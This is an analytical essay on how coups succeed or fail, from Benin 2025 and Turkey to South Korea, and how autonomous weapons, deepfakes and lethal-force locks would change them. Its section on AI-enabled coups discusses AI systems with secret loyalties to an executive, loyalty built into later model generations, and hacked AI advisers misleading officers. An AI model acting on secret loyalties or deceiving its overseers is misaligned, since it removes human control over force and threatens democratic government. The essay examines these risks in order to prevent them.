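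### Benin, December 2025

On 7 December soldiers appeared on Benin's national television and announced they had deposed President Patrice Talon. Vanguard's *Benin jails around 30 people, mostly soldiers, over foiled coup attempt* (2025) reports that loyal army units quickly defeated them with help from the Nigerian air force and French special forces, and that several people died. The plotters never captured Talon. Nigeria's government said its jets had helped drive them out of the television station and a military camp.

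At about 9 that morning, while the outcome was still open, a lieutenant colonel wrote "Congratulations Mr. President" in a WhatsApp group that included the alleged coup leader, Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, and several other officers. According to Benin Web TV (2026), he explained at a later trial that he had noticed suspicious movements and telephoned the army's chief of staff and the head of the national guard, but neither answered. Then he saw an armoured vehicle in his street and concluded that the coup had succeeded. He said he was on terrible terms with Tigri and feared that Tigri had sent men to arrest or kill him. The plotters appear to have been holding both generals at the time, which would explain the unanswered calls.

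On this account, he closely resembles the officers in Singh's theory. He had little information and no sympathy for the plotters, and he wanted to be on good terms with whoever had won. The rest of the group would also have learned from his message that another officer was accepting the coup.

This is only his account, though, and he gave it while on trial for advocating a crime against state security. In June he said the vehicle was parked in his street, but in July, according to Benin Web TV's *CRIET* (2026), he said it had sped through his neighbourhood. At the July hearing he also dismissed Tigri's message asking him for reinforcements as a "diversion". If the request was genuine, Tigri was seeking troops from an officer he disliked, which suggests he had few committed units of his own.

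The Nigerian strikes seem to have come after Benin's interior minister announced that the coup had failed, so loyal troops may already have contained it. Foreign forces are still an important limit on what plotters can achieve with a broadcast. Nigerian pilots did not have to guess which side most Beninese officers would join, and they did not risk punishment for opposing the winners. Intervening quickly seems to matter. After Niger's coup in July 2023, Nigeria and its neighbours threatened to intervene but never did, and Niger's army had already accepted its new rulers by the time they made the threat.

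### How the causes of failure differ

Baker and colleagues' model helps separate the causes. In the earlier example, a regime of strength 0.6 fell because everyone expected it to be weak and 83% of officers joined the coup, more than the 60% the plotters needed.

If a rival signal restores officers' shared expectation of a stronger regime, the share who join the coup falls from 83% to 46%, and the regime survives. Stalling can also save the regime, even if nobody's expectations change. If 30% of the officers who claim to have joined do nothing useful, the effective share falls from 83% to 58%, just short of what the plotters need. Armed resistance or foreign help can instead raise the regime's strength. If it reaches 0.9, the coup fails even when 83% of officers join.

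Officers respond to all of this at once. An officer who expects his colleagues to stall is less willing to join a coup, so refusal by a few can spread the same way support does. In Moscow, the rival signal came first and made the plotters expect refusal, while in Seoul, soldiers and police stalled first, which gave lawmakers time to send the rival signal. The Turkish police and the crowds probably helped each other, since people are more willing to confront tanks when armed officers are already on their side.

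These sequences matter for prevention. In Turkey, a government that relied on broadcasts alone would have needed luck, because some plotters kept shooting for hours after Erdoğan had spoken. In South Korea, legislators stopped Yoon without anyone using firearms against his troops. His soldiers hesitated, and the legislators voted to lift martial law before the troops could stop them.

### Whether counterweights fight or create doubt

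Turkey's police special forces are an example of counterbalancing. De Bruin explains in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that such forces also have access to the places coups target, so they can intercept an attempt.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with rival security forces, but that these rulers do not face fewer attempts. Creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt the following year. She explains in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021) that a rival force can cause resentment in the army. Her data cover security forces in 110 countries over fifty years and come from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and other sources.

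The effect of creating a guard on coup attempts is uncertain, because rulers who sense trouble in the army are more likely both to create one and to face a coup. De Bruin acknowledges that her evidence can't rule this out, according to The Strategy Bridge. The type of force may also matter. She found that more attempts followed the creation of popular militias and intelligence services, but found no statistically significant link for presidential guards or militarized police.

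The same difficulty could affect the finding on success, but probably in the opposite direction. If the most vulnerable rulers are the ones who build counterweights, coups against them should succeed more often, yet De Bruin finds that they succeed less often. She also finds that army strength correlates only weakly with coup success and with counterbalancing, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

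De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that the incentives of a counterweight's members to resist mattered much more than the barriers it created to coordination. Those barriers arise because commanders of separate forces rarely meet and would attract suspicion if they did.

A presidential guard's officers may fight even when they think the plotters are likely to win, whereas regular officers in the same position would change sides. The guard faces a commitment problem. Plotters can promise that it will keep its pay and privileges, but once in power they will not want a rival force beside the palace, and the guard has no way to hold them to the promise.

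Counterweights seem to work mainly by resisting. But resistance can save a ruler either by defeating the plotters or by making other officers doubt them, and De Bruin's comparison doesn't separate these effects. For example, a guard might hold a palace gate for only three hours. If officers elsewhere heard the shooting, they would know that the plotters had lied about having everyone's support, and that might be enough to keep the rest of the army loyal. Jerg Gutmann, who reviewed De Bruin's book, wanted a more game-theoretic treatment, and a model could be useful here.

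To separate the effects, a researcher would need to know when undecided units declared for the government. If they declared while the guard was still losing, doubt probably influenced them. If they waited until it had won, they were joining the stronger side. Either way, the guard had to be willing to fight, which the plain coordination account does not predict for a force that expects to lose.

De Bruin found that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war, but that an armed counterweight to the army, such as a guard unit, makes escalation more likely. Most officers fear a split in the army because they expect to go on serving in it. A guard unit that expects the plotters to disband it, or worse, has much less to lose from a split.

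A force that protects the leader from the army can also protect him from the law, as when Yoon used the presidential security service to resist arrest in January 2025, after his impeachment. De Bruin's book covers coups against rulers but not self-coups, so her results don't show that more counterbalancing would make a country safer from its own president.

### Whether Singh's theory could fail a test

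Rabinowitz, in *The Strategy Bridge*, argues that Singh overemphasizes control of information. If he were right, plotters who held the national media would usually win. Her counterexample is Turkey, where soldiers took over TRT, CNN Türk and the newspaper *Hürriyet* and still lost.

Turkey is a weaker counterexample than it looks because soldiers entered CNN Türk's studios hours after Erdoğan had used the channel to reach the public. They never had the control over information that plotters once gained by seizing a country's only radio station. We should also expect some failures even if holding a broadcaster helps a lot. In the earlier example of an officer who sees plotters still holding the station the next morning, one group in three had no wide support. Orbach's German case supports Singh's argument, since the plotters of July 1944 failed to take the radio stations and their supporters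 began to desert after the propaganda minister announced over the air that Hitler was alive.

Rabinowitz also gives the reply in Singh's book, which is that the quality of the message matters as well as control of the channel. In Singh's account, Hugo Chávez's 1992 attempt had widespread support but failed because the plotters conveyed a garbled message. Orbach likewise treats "believe" as the key word in the theory. On this view, capturing a studio helps plotters only if it changes what officers believe, and the Moscow committee's broadcasts changed those beliefs in the wrong direction.

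A garbled message is a sensible explanation for why some plotters held key positions and still failed. But if a scholar judges the message by whether the coup succeeded, no coup could count against the theory. Singh's reading of Ghana in 1967 comes close to this, since he counts an attempt that loyal officers broke up as evidence for the power of messaging.

Researchers could still show the theory to be wrong by finding out what officers believed before the outcome was clear. This is easier now than in the period Singh studied, because phones leave dated records like the WhatsApp message in Benin. If such records showed that most officers in a capital thought at 9 a.m. that the plotters had won, and that the coup collapsed at noon without any new information reaching them, that would be strong evidence against Singh. One frightened lieutenant colonel's mistaken belief is not strong evidence,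 since he may have been almost alone in holding it.

It would also count against Singh's theory if many officers fought for a side they expected to lose. Turkey has at least one possible case. Ömer Halisdemir, a sergeant at the special forces headquarters, acted on his commander's order and shot a rebel general who had come to take command there. The general's men then killed him. He can hardly have expected to survive, so it would be a stretch to say he was joining the likely winner. A theory about what most officers do can accommodate a few such people, but a few people in key positions may be enough to change the result of a coup.

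Some of Singh's narrower claims are easier to test. According to Orbach, Singh concludes that civilians don't really matter during a coup unless they can strongly influence officers. Turkey counts against this, because crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks, and so does South Korea if self-coups are included. Orbach also says Singh claims that street demonstrations are unlikely to stop a "successful" coup. Worded that way, the claim is nearly true by definition, since a coup stopped by demonstrators would not be successful.

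Another of Rabinowitz's objections seems more serious than the one about broadcasters. Plotters may get access to the media, and find a receptive audience, because soldiers or the public already regard the government as illegitimate. The message would then reflect support that already existed. Singh could answer that officers still need to learn how many others feel the same way, but it would be unclear in each case how much the message adds.

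Researchers could compare the success rates of attempts in which the plotters held the main broadcaster and attempts in which they didn't. If the true rates were 60% and 45%, a study would need about 350 attempts, evenly divided, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The main lists of coup attempts are long enough for this. But researchers would also have to record how much support the plotters had before they moved, since wide support probably makes both a station and a leader easier to capture.

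## What autonomous forces would add to a coup before firing

Coup plotters have always needed people to stand in the right places, and in several failed attempts some of those people stalled or gave up. Machines that obeyed one commander would not stall or give up. No recorded coup attempt has relied on autonomous forces, so the evidence on what they can do comes from war, mainly in Ukraine.

### What machines can do without firing

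CNN's *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) quotes President Volodymyr Zelensky's claim that Ukrainian drones and robots carried out more than 22,000 missions in the three months to April 2026. *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, published by the government-linked Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, puts the figure for August alone above 25,000. If both figures count the same thing, the monthly rate more than tripled. Many of these missions carry supplies or wounded soldiers.

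The best-documented robots are remote-controlled from miles away, so they fall outside the definition of an autonomous force. Each one still depends on a pilot who could refuse orders.

Ukrainian accounts suggest that machines can sometimes take a position just by being present. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a robot unit, told CNN that in the summer of 2025 his land robots and drones captured a Russian position without firing, and two Russian soldiers surrendered to them. Kottasová and colleagues note that this is hard to corroborate. His corps also said that a single robot with a machine gun held off a Russian advance for 45 days. Kirichenko (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* that its crew reloaded it every 48 hours, so it is weaker evidence that machines can hold a position without firing.

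Kirichenko argues that drones cannot replace infantry. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told CNN that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory, much as tanks do without infantry. A capital during a coup is easier to hold because the time is short (the attempts in Turkey and South Korea were over in less than a day), but harder because civilians will walk right up to the machine. A human sentry can argue with them, recognize a minister or fetch a sergeant.

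Obstruction is the coup task that existing machines come closest to performing, because a vehicle parked across a road blocks it whether or not anyone is inside. In Seoul in December 2024, lawmakers got past a cordon of soldiers and police, some of whom were stalling. Machines that kept the doors shut might have left the assembly short of a majority. It is conjecture that such machines could tell lawmakers from staff, or hold back a determined crowd without hurting anyone. An unarmed heavy vehicle can also kill people if it keeps moving when they stand in front of it.

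Drones already watch large areas well. Tollast says aerial observation has made movement near the Ukrainian front almost deadly, though that is because weapons then strike what the cameras find. In a coup, observation without weapons would mainly show plotters whether loyal units had left their barracks. Software that identified wavering officers would be far more useful to them, but nobody has shown that it would work.

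Surveillance could also protect a bluff. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who researches the subject, says that officers who dislike a new leader can't easily meet to find out whether they agree, because being seen opposing him is dangerous. This suggests that officers who knew drones were following them would meet even less and take longer to discover how many others shared their doubts.

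The captured Russians are also relevant to detention because they followed orders from machines with no captor in sight. Machines could watch the doors of a residence and warn the plotters of a rescue, and a prisoner can't persuade a machine as he might a guard. But no fielded machine seems able to arrest a president, care for him if he falls ill or get him to resign on television, so plotters would still need some people for those tasks.

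Machines would probably help plotters least in disrupting communications. Jamming is routine in Ukraine, and Kirichenko notes that land robots are harder to jam than aerial drones. Most governments can also order telephone companies to shut down their networks, which takes very few people. Cutting off communications in a capital keeps loyal officers from comparing notes, but it also keeps people from hearing that the coup is winning, and remote-controlled robots may lose contact with their pilots. Autonomous robots would cope better because they can carry on under general orders when the link fails.

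Speaking from memory on a podcast, Davidson described studies in which AI was about as persuasive as the most persuasive humans. In one, University of Zurich researchers had AI accounts argue with people on a Reddit forum. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, expected that the study would never be published because the forum bars AI from posing as human. The studies also tested whether AI could change someone's opinion on a topic, and Singh's Ghanaian officers mostly didn't choose sides based on such opinions. To sway officers like them, an AI system would have to change what they expected their colleagues to do, and they would have to trust what it told them about those colleagues.

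### The people whose cooperation a coup needs

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a much larger role for AI in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even a dictator depends on soldiers to enforce his orders, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, all of whom can refuse. They argue that if AI systems could do these people's jobs, he would no longer need their consent, and a very small group, or even one person, could stage a coup in an established democracy.

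The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors wrote in April 2025 that such AI was well beyond existing systems, although many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. They name three risk factors.

With singular loyalty, an institution's AI systems openly put one leader's orders first. A head of state could justify this publicly by saying that military machines should obey the commander-in-chief, as weapons always have. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government facing a hostile rival rushes to deploy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which should prevail when they conflict.

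AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve the army or the government while working for somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that built them. That executive could have one generation of AI systems build the same loyalty into the next, until the military bought systems that had it. Researchers have already trained AI models to deceive users about their intentions, but Davidson and his co-authors describe that deception as basic and easy to discover.

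The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else. This could matter even in an army of humans. In another scenario, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. The plotters hack it and use it to tell these officers, all at once, that the coup has broad support and is already settled. The plotters then take the main government buildings without serious opposition.

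That scenario closely fits Singh's account of making a fact. An officer would read the advice alone, but if he knew most of his colleagues used the same system, he could infer that they had just read it too. The advice would then work almost like a broadcast. It would stop working once a few officers suspected a hack, because the same suspicion would apply to every copy.

The risk factors reinforce one another. For example, a president with exclusive access to a brilliant AI strategist could ask it how to get loyal robots into the army. Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI: a command structure that favours one person, secret loyalties, hacking, and secretly building a new force. Only the last could work in a country whose army had not widely deployed such systems.

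They add that the whole army need not be automated, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening. A few battalions can rarely do this by fighting the rest of the army. They usually have to persuade other officers that the contest is over, which is easier when those officers can see that whole battalions of their colleagues have changed sides.

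### How Davidson uses coup research

In the interview, Davidson recommends Singh's *Seizing Power* and calls its thesis fairly compelling. In one example he takes from the book, a plotter tells a meeting of generals that they have all agreed to a coup. Some may have agreed and others may have been vague, but if nobody objects, each general leaves thinking that the others support the coup.

Davidson says a third of an army couldn't beat the other two-thirds if the two-thirds had common knowledge that they were all on the same side, because the plotters would be outgunned. But he thinks even a tenth of the army could win if it took the main buildings, silenced key commanders and left everyone else unsure what their colleagues thought.

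He later applies the same reasoning to machines. He says that if 10% of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the plotter would have a fait accompli.

Davidson's 10% goes further than Singh's evidence. Human officers who stay out of a coup are waiting to see who will win, and a televised speech by the president can bring them back in. Machines designed to stay inactive would not respond to the speech unless somebody had the authority to reactivate them. The figure is a plausible deduction about how such machines would behave, but there are no cases to test it on.

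He is also cautious about parts of the threat. He says future armies will probably have hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, and that the idea of robots replacing soldiers one for one is a simplification. It might be very hard for one company to control everything secretly. He puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and calls the number "very made up".

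### What happens to the coordination game

The model that Baker and colleagues fitted to coups has no machines in it, but a small extension shows what they might do. Suppose that a share m of the armed forces consists of machines certain to obey the plotters, and that each counts as much as the soldier it replaced. If a share a of the remaining humans join, the coup succeeds when

m + (1 − m)a ≥ θ,

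where θ is again the strength of the regime. When private information is nearly perfect, the strongest regime that the coup can bring down becomes

θ* = (b + m)/(1 + b).

If b, the reward for joining a winning coup, is 1 and there are no machines, the threshold is 0.5, as before. If machines make up a fifth of the force, it rises to 0.6. A regime of strength 0.6 would then fall, even though the machines supply only a third of the support the plotters need. Humans supply the rest, because each knows that fewer colleagues have to join.

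The other machines' behavior matters at least as much. In the table below, the plotters need 60% of the forces that take part, which excludes inactive machines.

| Machines that obey the plotters | Other machines | Humans | Share of the humans the plotters need |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 60% |
| 20% | None | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 60%, inactive | 30% | 47% |
| 10% | 60%, defending the government | 30% | More than all of them |
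| 10% | 90%, inactive | None | Nobody left to persuade |

The bottom row is Davidson's case. The third and fourth rows describe the same army with different instructions for a crisis. Inactivity leaves the outcome to whoever still has forces that will act, though designers might well choose it because few people want robots to decide who is president. Instructions to defend the government avoid this problem if the threat comes from a colonel, but they make things much worse if it comes from the president.

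Fewer recruits would also mean fewer people who could betray the plot. Forethought makes this point about building weapons in secret, where human workers might blow the whistle, and it seems just as true of planning a coup.

On the other hand, robots should be worse than soldiers at making a fact. A soldier outside a ministry shows that at least one soldier has defected, and probably his officers too, while a robot there shows only who controls it. In the earlier example, seeing plotters still in the state broadcaster raised an officer's estimate that they had wide support from 40% to 67%, because isolated plotters could hold it only 30% of the time. If robots let isolated plotters hold it 80% of the time, the same sight would raise his estimate only to 43%, and he would stay out if he was waiting for even odds.

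He would still learn something about the plotters' force, though. A soldier's defection reveals little about regiments across the country, but robots of the same model may all take orders through the same system. If one obeys the plotters, perhaps the other 500 do as well. Davidson and his co-authors warn that military AI systems built by one supplier could share the same vulnerabilities, and an officer who knew this might reasonably fear that the plotters controlled all the robots. He might therefore decide that resistance was hopeless without believing that any human supported the coup.

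The published support for this argument is uneven. Singh's interviews and case studies support the claim that officers follow their expectations of one another. Forethought argues that machines could replace people who might refuse, but it bases this on what future AI could do, since there are no cases yet. Two other claims are inferences from coup research: that robots are weaker evidence of support than soldiers are, and that one robot may reveal a lot about its fleet.

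### When a coup becomes a battle

Singh's theory works because soldiers care who wins, fear punishment and don't want to kill their colleagues. Machines might have none of these motives. If they replaced most soldiers, there would be few people left to bluff, and a broadcast claiming victory would not make a government's robots change sides. Two leaders who each controlled part of an automated army could only find out who was stronger by fighting. Coups would then look much more like the small battles Luttwak described, and weapon release could decide them.

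Davidson concedes the central point, that a minority is outgunned once the majority knows it is united. The majority of a human army rarely knows this during a coup. A government whose machines reliably reported their status and obeyed its orders would know from the start that the majority was united, and a plotter with a third of the machines could not talk the rest out of fighting.

Numbers matter far more in that kind of contest. In Lanchester's square law, a textbook model of two forces shooting at each other, a side's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. In this model, a side with twice as many identical machines destroys the other and keeps 87% of its own, but a side that cannot fire loses however many machines it has.

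Autonomous forces might also make plotters more willing to start a fight. In the two-officer game, when the penalty for a split in the army was 10 points, an officer needed to be 92% sure of his colleague before he began a coup. Destroying robots does less harm to an army's cohesion than killing soldiers, and robots have no comrades to avenge them. If that reduced the penalty to 1 point, an officer would need to be only 67% sure. More officers would then attempt coups, and more of them would meet armed resistance.

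Machines have already fought something close to a battle with each other, though in a war between states. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones stopped the attack. No wavering officer was there for either side to win over.

This is a strong objection, but it applies best to an automated force split between rivals. If every machine obeyed the same president, he would have no army to fight. Davidson expects such a president to use no more force than necessary, because he would still want people to accept his rule. The president would ignore the courts and the legislature, send drones to clear protests, and dismiss or jail officials who refused to cooperate. The decisive step would have been choosing, perhaps years earlier, whom the machines should obey. Firing would still matter if crowds or police resisted him, just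 as the threat of firing matters in many bloodless coups.

A split force need not end in a battle either, because one side might hack the other's machines and switch them off. The machines' commanders would still have to choose sides. Filan suggests that an admiral who makes his robots loyal to himself would still need other admirals to join him. Davidson thinks the people who buy the robots and set up their software would be better placed than the admirals to secure the robots' loyalty. Either way, a coordination game among thousands of soldiers would shrink to one among a handful of people. Ten people could all talk one-on-one in 45 conversations, so plotters would gain much less from holding the radio station and more from knowing the right people.

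A force that mixes soldiers and machines is a nearer prospect than a fully autonomous one. Zinkevych said in April 2026 that the goal was to replace a third of the infantry with drones and robots that year. In such an army, most of the people whose expectations matter would still be soldiers, and a plotter could still deceive them. His machines could take the first positions without anyone refusing, but he would then have to persuade the soldiers in the usual way. The calculation above suggests that even a modest share of obedient machines could help him considerably.

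A mixed force is therefore worrying in a different way from an automated one. It combines some machines that cannot refuse orders with many soldiers who can still be bluffed, so a coup might need very little shooting. As the human share shrinks, plotters gain less from bluffing and more from being able to fire, unless one person already controls nearly everything. It is hard to say when the ability to fire would matter more than bluffing, because that depends on how control of the machines is divided and whether the remaining soldiers have the skills and access to stop them.

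### Forged announcements

AI can also forge the announcements that plotters traditionally had to seize a studio to broadcast. Gabon had an early scare over a video suspected of being forged, although it was probably genuine.

President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and went abroad for treatment. At New Year his government released a recorded address in which his face and eyes moved strangely, and some opponents called it a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 a small group of soldiers led by Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang took over the state radio station in Libreville. They said the address had strengthened doubts about the president's ability to govern and called on the public to rise up. Security forces ended the attempt within hours. Specialists who later examined the video found no convincing evidence of forgery, and the stroke could explain how Bongo looked.

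Bongo had been absent for more than two months when his government released a video address to show that he was still in charge. The address left some viewers more doubtful than before, and that doubt could help the soldiers even if the video was real. His absence might have prompted a coup attempt anyway. But once people know that a president's image can be forged, a real recording may no longer settle whether he is fit, free or even alive.

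In 2025, false reports of coups became common. In May, social media users claimed that soldiers had overthrown President Alassane Ouattara of Côte d'Ivoire. Legalbrief's *Ivory Coast suffers fake coup reports*, which summarizes BBC reporting, says that AI-generated and presenter-led reports gained millions of views on YouTube. According to CJID's *Inside the Coup that Never Happened*, the story kept spreading despite denials, and some posts added that the head of the armed forces had been executed. Dubawa's *14-year-old video used to spread falsehoods about coup in Ivory Coast* traced one clip, which was not made with AI, to the arrest of Ouattara's predecessor in 2011. Dubawa's *2025 four ridiculous claims on coups in West Africa* attributes the false story to foreign interference, probably from neighbouring countries.

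In December a video from an invented French television channel announced that a colonel had overthrown President Emmanuel Macron. Nichol reports in *African leader fooled by fake report of French 'coup'* that it had more than 16 million views and that an African president contacted Macron in concern. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Coup in France, Causes International Alarm* (2025) reports that Meta refused or delayed taking it down. The video fooled a head of state who was far away, but people in Paris could see for themselves that there was no coup. Officers in a distant garrison could check by telephone, but might not manage it within the hour.

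None of these forgeries seems to have set off a real attempt. Most imitated a reporter announcing a coup, which is less useful to plotters than a senior officer endorsing one. iAfrica's *Nigerian Military Disowns AI-Generated Video of Defence Chief Making Political Statements* describes a forgery from August 2026 that came closer to such an endorsement, a fake recording of General Olufemi Oluyede taking sides in politics. The military denied it the same week and listed its five verified channels. During a coup, it might have had only an hour to respond, and the plotters might have controlled some of those channels.

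Fake footage of crowds could also mislead officers, since real crowds can show them what the public thinks of a leader. Anand reports in *AI Clip Shared as Venezuelans Gathered on Streets* that after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January 2026, the same AI-generated clip of a crowd was shared both as people mourning his removal and as people celebrating it. Its creator had labelled it as AI-generated, but many copies had lost the label.

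Forgery could help plotters in the short time before anyone checks. A forged message from a general, sent to every officer's phone, might persuade some of them, and others might act because they think their colleagues believe it. But forgery also makes genuine announcements less persuasive. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 40% chance that a coup has wide support, and that a respected general endorses 90% of widely supported coups and 10% of isolated ones. The general's endorsement should raise his estimate to 86%. If forgery lets isolated plotters show such an endorsement 55% of the time, it should raise his estimate only to 52%. If isolated plotters can show one as often as plotters with wide support, his estimate should stay at 40%.

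Doubt about whether a broadcast is real can remove the advantage of reaching everyone at once. In the earlier model, a broadcast could help plotters coordinate a defection only if it was fairly accurate. When officers' private errors have a standard deviation of 1, a report with a standard deviation of 0.5 raises public precision to 5, above the limit of about 2.51, so officers might all join or all stay out. If the possibility of forgery doubles the report's standard deviation to 1, public precision is only 2, and the strength of the regime determines the result again. This assumes that officers know how unreliable the report is, which they probably wouldn't during a country's first convincing forgery.

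Fear of forgery can also hurt governments. *Video of Spanish coup a case of AI imagination* (Dirga, 2025) debunked a clip of armed men storming Spain's congress. Armed men did storm it in February 1981, and King Juan Carlos appeared on television that night in uniform to order the army to uphold the constitution. He also telephoned regional commanders, who knew his voice. Today, an officer who feared forgery might doubt both the broadcast and the call.

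People still seem to treat a national broadcaster as a check on other reports. When Dubawa rejected a video claiming that President Paul Biya of Cameroon had fallen in June 2025, part of its evidence was that the state broadcaster had not reported it. After the real coup in Guinea-Bissau that November, a TikTok account falsely announced a three-year transition, but national television showed the new leader being sworn in for a one-year term.

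If officers trust recordings less, they should give more weight to things that are hard to fake, such as what a friend in the capital sees in person. Holding physical positions may then matter more to plotters, especially if other officers know the soldiers there. Robots could hold the same positions, but the friend couldn't tell from seeing them how much of the army supported the coup.

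## What a lock on lethal force would stop and what it would miss

Suppose machines had done the soldiers' work in five of the coup attempts described above, and none of them could use lethal force until a separate authority agreed. The table below sorts what the plotters did or ordered into steps that would have needed that authority's consent and steps that would not. This thought experiment uses selected cases, so it does not estimate how often a lock would work.

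| Attempt | No consent needed | Consent needed | Likely effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe, 2017 | Convoys, roadblocks, the broadcaster, the airport, the guard on Mugabe | Any lethal force in the arrests of his allies | Almost none |
| South Korea, 2024 | The cordon around parliament, the removal of lawmakers | Nothing | None |
| Chile, 1973 | Taking Valparaíso, surrounding the palace | Shelling and bombing the palace, attacking radio transmitters | A siege that the junta would probably still have won |
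| Turkey, 2016 | Blocking the bridges, taking the public broadcaster, holding Akar | Attacking the police, bombing parliament, firing on crowds | Far fewer deaths, and failure all the same |
| Benin, 2025 | Taking state television, holding two generals | Firing on loyal units | Failure, perhaps sooner |

A refusal to use lethal force probably wouldn't have changed who ended up in power in any of the five cases. South Korea is the most worrying case, because machines that didn't delay might have prevented the vote without ever triggering the lock.

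The table may still understate the lock's effect. It is based on the assumption that a roadblock works just as well when the machines behind it can't shoot, but drivers who knew about the lock might have gone around.

Lethal force also includes driving a heavy vehicle into a crowd, which a break in the firing circuit would not prevent. A rule requiring approval for any lethal act would cover this, provided that the vehicle could detect that it was about to hit people.

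### Existing rules also center on engagement

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that weapon systems with autonomous functions let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon system by its ability, once activated, to choose and attack targets without further human help.

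The directive is broader than a release lock in that it also covers non-lethal force by weapon systems. But it excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and anything else that is not a weapon system. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the 2023 text replaced "manned and unmanned platforms" with "armed platforms", which makes clear that an unarmed surveillance drone falls outside it. A driverless truck parked across a palace gate would also fall outside it, as would software that shut down a telephone network. The directive binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the CIA is exempt and that no government-wide policy covers autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

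Even for armed machines, the directive mainly guards against accidents and intruders. It aims to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. A general who orders machines to fire on a palace intends the attack. He would be breaking the law, which the directive tells him to obey, but anti-tamper devices and reliability tests would not stop him.

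On 5 June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order an update within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September. There seems to be no public report of a new text, though the department may have finished one without publishing it.

Most of the debate about the update also concerns targets. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would prevent friendly fire. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system. That would cover a drone that finds targets for other machines, but not a vehicle that only blocks a door. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* comes closer to the problem. It warns that autonomy may come to lie in a network of platforms, and that definitions based on the individual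 weapon could then miss it.

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee took a similar approach, endorsing rules that would require human supervision, a way to stop a system, and records of how it selected targets (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The defence bill containing them was not yet law in mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain.

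Surveillance is the only activity short of firing that has had its own dispute. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang calls the Pentagon's response unprecedented coercion of a prominent American technology firm. He also notes that the Senate committee's text has less specific protections against domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills.

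Trump's memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" but leaves commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum supports constitutional rights and civil liberties in words only. Neither the memorandum nor EPIC's criticism deals with machines that surround a parliament.

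These rules start with the moment of attack because they were meant to prevent accidents in war and attacks on the wrong people.

### What happens when everyone knows about the lock

The guard commander in the earlier example should resist the rebels at his gate if he thinks the chance that they will shoot is below 20%. Suppose that he would put it at 30% for ordinary troops. If he faces machines instead, and thinks there is a probability L that their lock will hold, the chance becomes

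0.3 × (1 − L),

which is below 20% once L is more than one-third. A lock that he only half believes in is therefore enough to make him keep the gate shut. If he expected the rebels to be ruthless and put the original chance at 80%, he would need to be more than 75% sure of the lock.

This inference from coup research suggests that a known lock could do far more than the table of five cases implies. Some bloodless coups succeed because guards like this one open the gate. If those guards kept it shut, plotters would need consent to fire even in coups with no recorded shooting.

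The effect should be larger if the lock is common knowledge. An officer who learns of it privately may still expect his colleagues to give in, which gives him good reason to give in too. A government that wants the lock to deter plotters should therefore demonstrate it publicly, in front of officers from every service.

Armies have a serious reason not to make robots wait for permission to fire, because an enemy who knows about the requirement will try to jam the channel that carries the permission. Designers could let the machines fire freely in wartime, but then a plotter would need only a war, or something that looked like one, to get around the lock. Yoon's conviction over the drones sent into North Korea concerned such a pretext.

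Some officers won't believe the lock works, whatever the government says. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy prevent them from doing so. The makers of the Altius drone reportedly require an operator to approve each attack, although it could carry out the whole mission alone. An officer who knew that a lock was only a standing instruction would have to consider whether the plotters had changed it.

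A lock also removes only the threat of gunfire, and a vehicle parked across a road still blocks it. But when people don't expect the vehicle to shoot, they climb over it or tow it away. The South Korean lawmakers who pushed past armed soldiers presumably doubted that the soldiers would fire, and a lock that people trusted would give a crowd the same confidence about machines.

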